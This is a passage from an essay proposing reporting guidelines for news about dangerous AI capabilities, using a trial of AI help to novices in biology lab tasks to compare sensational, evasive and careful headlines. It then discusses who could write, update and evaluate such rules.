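Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. On a basic cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range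 from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

A newspaper could report this trial in at least three ways. All the wording in the table is invented.

| Version | Headline | Opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational | AI is training amateurs to make killer viruses | Terrifying new research shows that anyone with a chatbot can now learn to build a deadly virus at home. |
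| Evasive | Researchers study AI in the laboratory | A new study of how students use AI tools in biology has produced mixed results. |
| Following the adapted rules | Mid-2025 AI gave beginners no clear edge in lab trial | Beginners who used the leading AI models of mid-2025 were not clearly more likely to complete a demanding set of biology tasks than those with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit and newer models may help more. |

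The sensational version is almost entirely wrong. The virus was harmless, 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks, and the work took place in a fully equipped laboratory, not at home. "Anyone" and "now" suggest that the weapon is easy to make, and "terrifying" prompts fear before readers know what happened.

The evasive version leaves out the reason for the trial. A health official skimming the news would pass over it, and "mixed results" could describe almost any study. The vagueness also protects no one, since the paper is public. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had already assessed the risks and approved publication.

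Reassurance can also be a mistake. The title of one Effective Altruism Forum post begins *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) That wording treats the lack of a significant difference as proof of no difference. The post reasonably argues that beginners may be the wrong people to test, because AI could become dangerous sooner by helping experts. The careful headline therefore specifies beginners.

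"Mid-2025" is the most important phrase in the careful version. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic's precautionary classification of Opus 5.5 came a year after the trial ended. A reader who finds the article a year later needs the date in the headline, where a search engine will show it.

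"No clear edge" is accurate whether the true benefit is zero or modest. The headline mentions a lab trial instead of a virus, which would be evasive if the article never mentioned the virus. The second sentence should explain that the tasks stood in for making a virus and that the researchers wanted to know whether AI could help someone misuse biology, so that readers get this information with its context. The next sentence can give the raw numbers, four of 77 and five of 76, which are easier to judge than percentages of such small groups.

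The article should also mention a second study from the same month. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI did substantially better than those with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses the two studies together. Covering only one would leave readers too calm or too frightened, because together the studies suggest that the AI of the time helped beginners much more with knowledge than with physical work.

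The careful article would leave out details such as the task on which the models made the most mistakes. Hong and colleagues identify that task, and other researchers need to know it. General readers don't, and neither the headline nor the argument depends on it. The article should say that the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, because this limits what their success would mean outside the trial.

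Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the announcement from the non-profit that ran the trial, follows most of these rules. It describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and says that the confidence intervals are wide. It also compares passing a written biology test with memorising a driver's manual, which is clear without sounding exciting. Its careful headline will probably attract fewer readers than "killer viruses" would, and this is the main drawback of careful headlines.

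### Who could write and maintain the rules

Suicide reporting guidelines seem to work better when journalists help write them. Suicide researchers led the work on WHO's current version, and the reviewers included journalists from *The Guardian* and KFF Health News. SAVE (2018) describes a consensus process for the American recommendations that involved news organisations, reporters, journalism schools and internet safety experts. WHO also says that guidelines must be adapted locally to be effective.

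A similar group for dangerous capabilities could start with a journalism institute such as Poynter and a biosecurity non-profit, with computer security researchers and independent AI evaluators as members. Companies would have to take part, because they run many of the tests, but they should not control the text. The Hong trial offers a reasonable limit on their influence. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had one representative on its advisory board and no authority over the design. Governments know things about threats that nobody else does, but they also buy and use these systems, so a rule requiring official permission to publish would be even harder to defend here than it is for suicide in New Zealand.

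The group would need to write separate advice for scientists and companies, because dangerous details usually come from them and reporters can't publish details they never receive. Atanda and colleagues have already written a procedure for deciding what to release. The group could add a page on headlines, comparisons and dates alongside it.

Written rules cannot anticipate every story. Samaritans runs a media advice team that journalists can contact while they are covering a death. An equivalent team for capabilities would need members who know enough to recognise a dangerous detail and can advise a newsroom to leave it out without explaining why. It would also need to reply in time for a reporter with a deadline that evening. Atanda and colleagues describe a similar service that was little used. By one account, the government intended the US biosecurity board to give technical help on difficult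 experiments whenever researchers asked. Few consulted it, and it has offered no such help since the bird flu dispute of 2012.

The rules would also need more frequent revision than WHO's, which have gone six to nine years between editions. METR's commentary recommends running trials like Hong's about every six months. The advice on wording could stay the same for years. A short, dated supplement for reporters could list what current models can and cannot do, with revisions after each round of trials. If nobody would pay to keep the supplement current, it would be better not to publish one, because an outdated list of reassuring facts could do more harm than no list.

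Checking whether newsrooms follow the rules is becoming easier. *The role of generative artificial intelligence in evaluating adherence to responsible press* examines whether AI can assess suicide coverage in three languages. The same approach could be used to score thousands of articles about AI and biology, with people rechecking a sample. Newsrooms should be trained in the rules at randomly chosen times, so that researchers don't mistake a general change in journalism for an effect of the rules, as could easily have happened in Germany.

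Researchers can test whether the rules help readers understand the news, even though nobody can measure whether the rules prevent attacks. They could randomly assign people to read the sensational or the careful account of the Hong trial, then ask who took part, what the AI helped with and how certain the result was. If 50% of one group and 65% of the other answered correctly, a study with about 170 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would take days and put nobody at risk. If readers of the careful version understood no more than readers of the sensational one, the rules should be rewritten before any editor is asked to adopt them.
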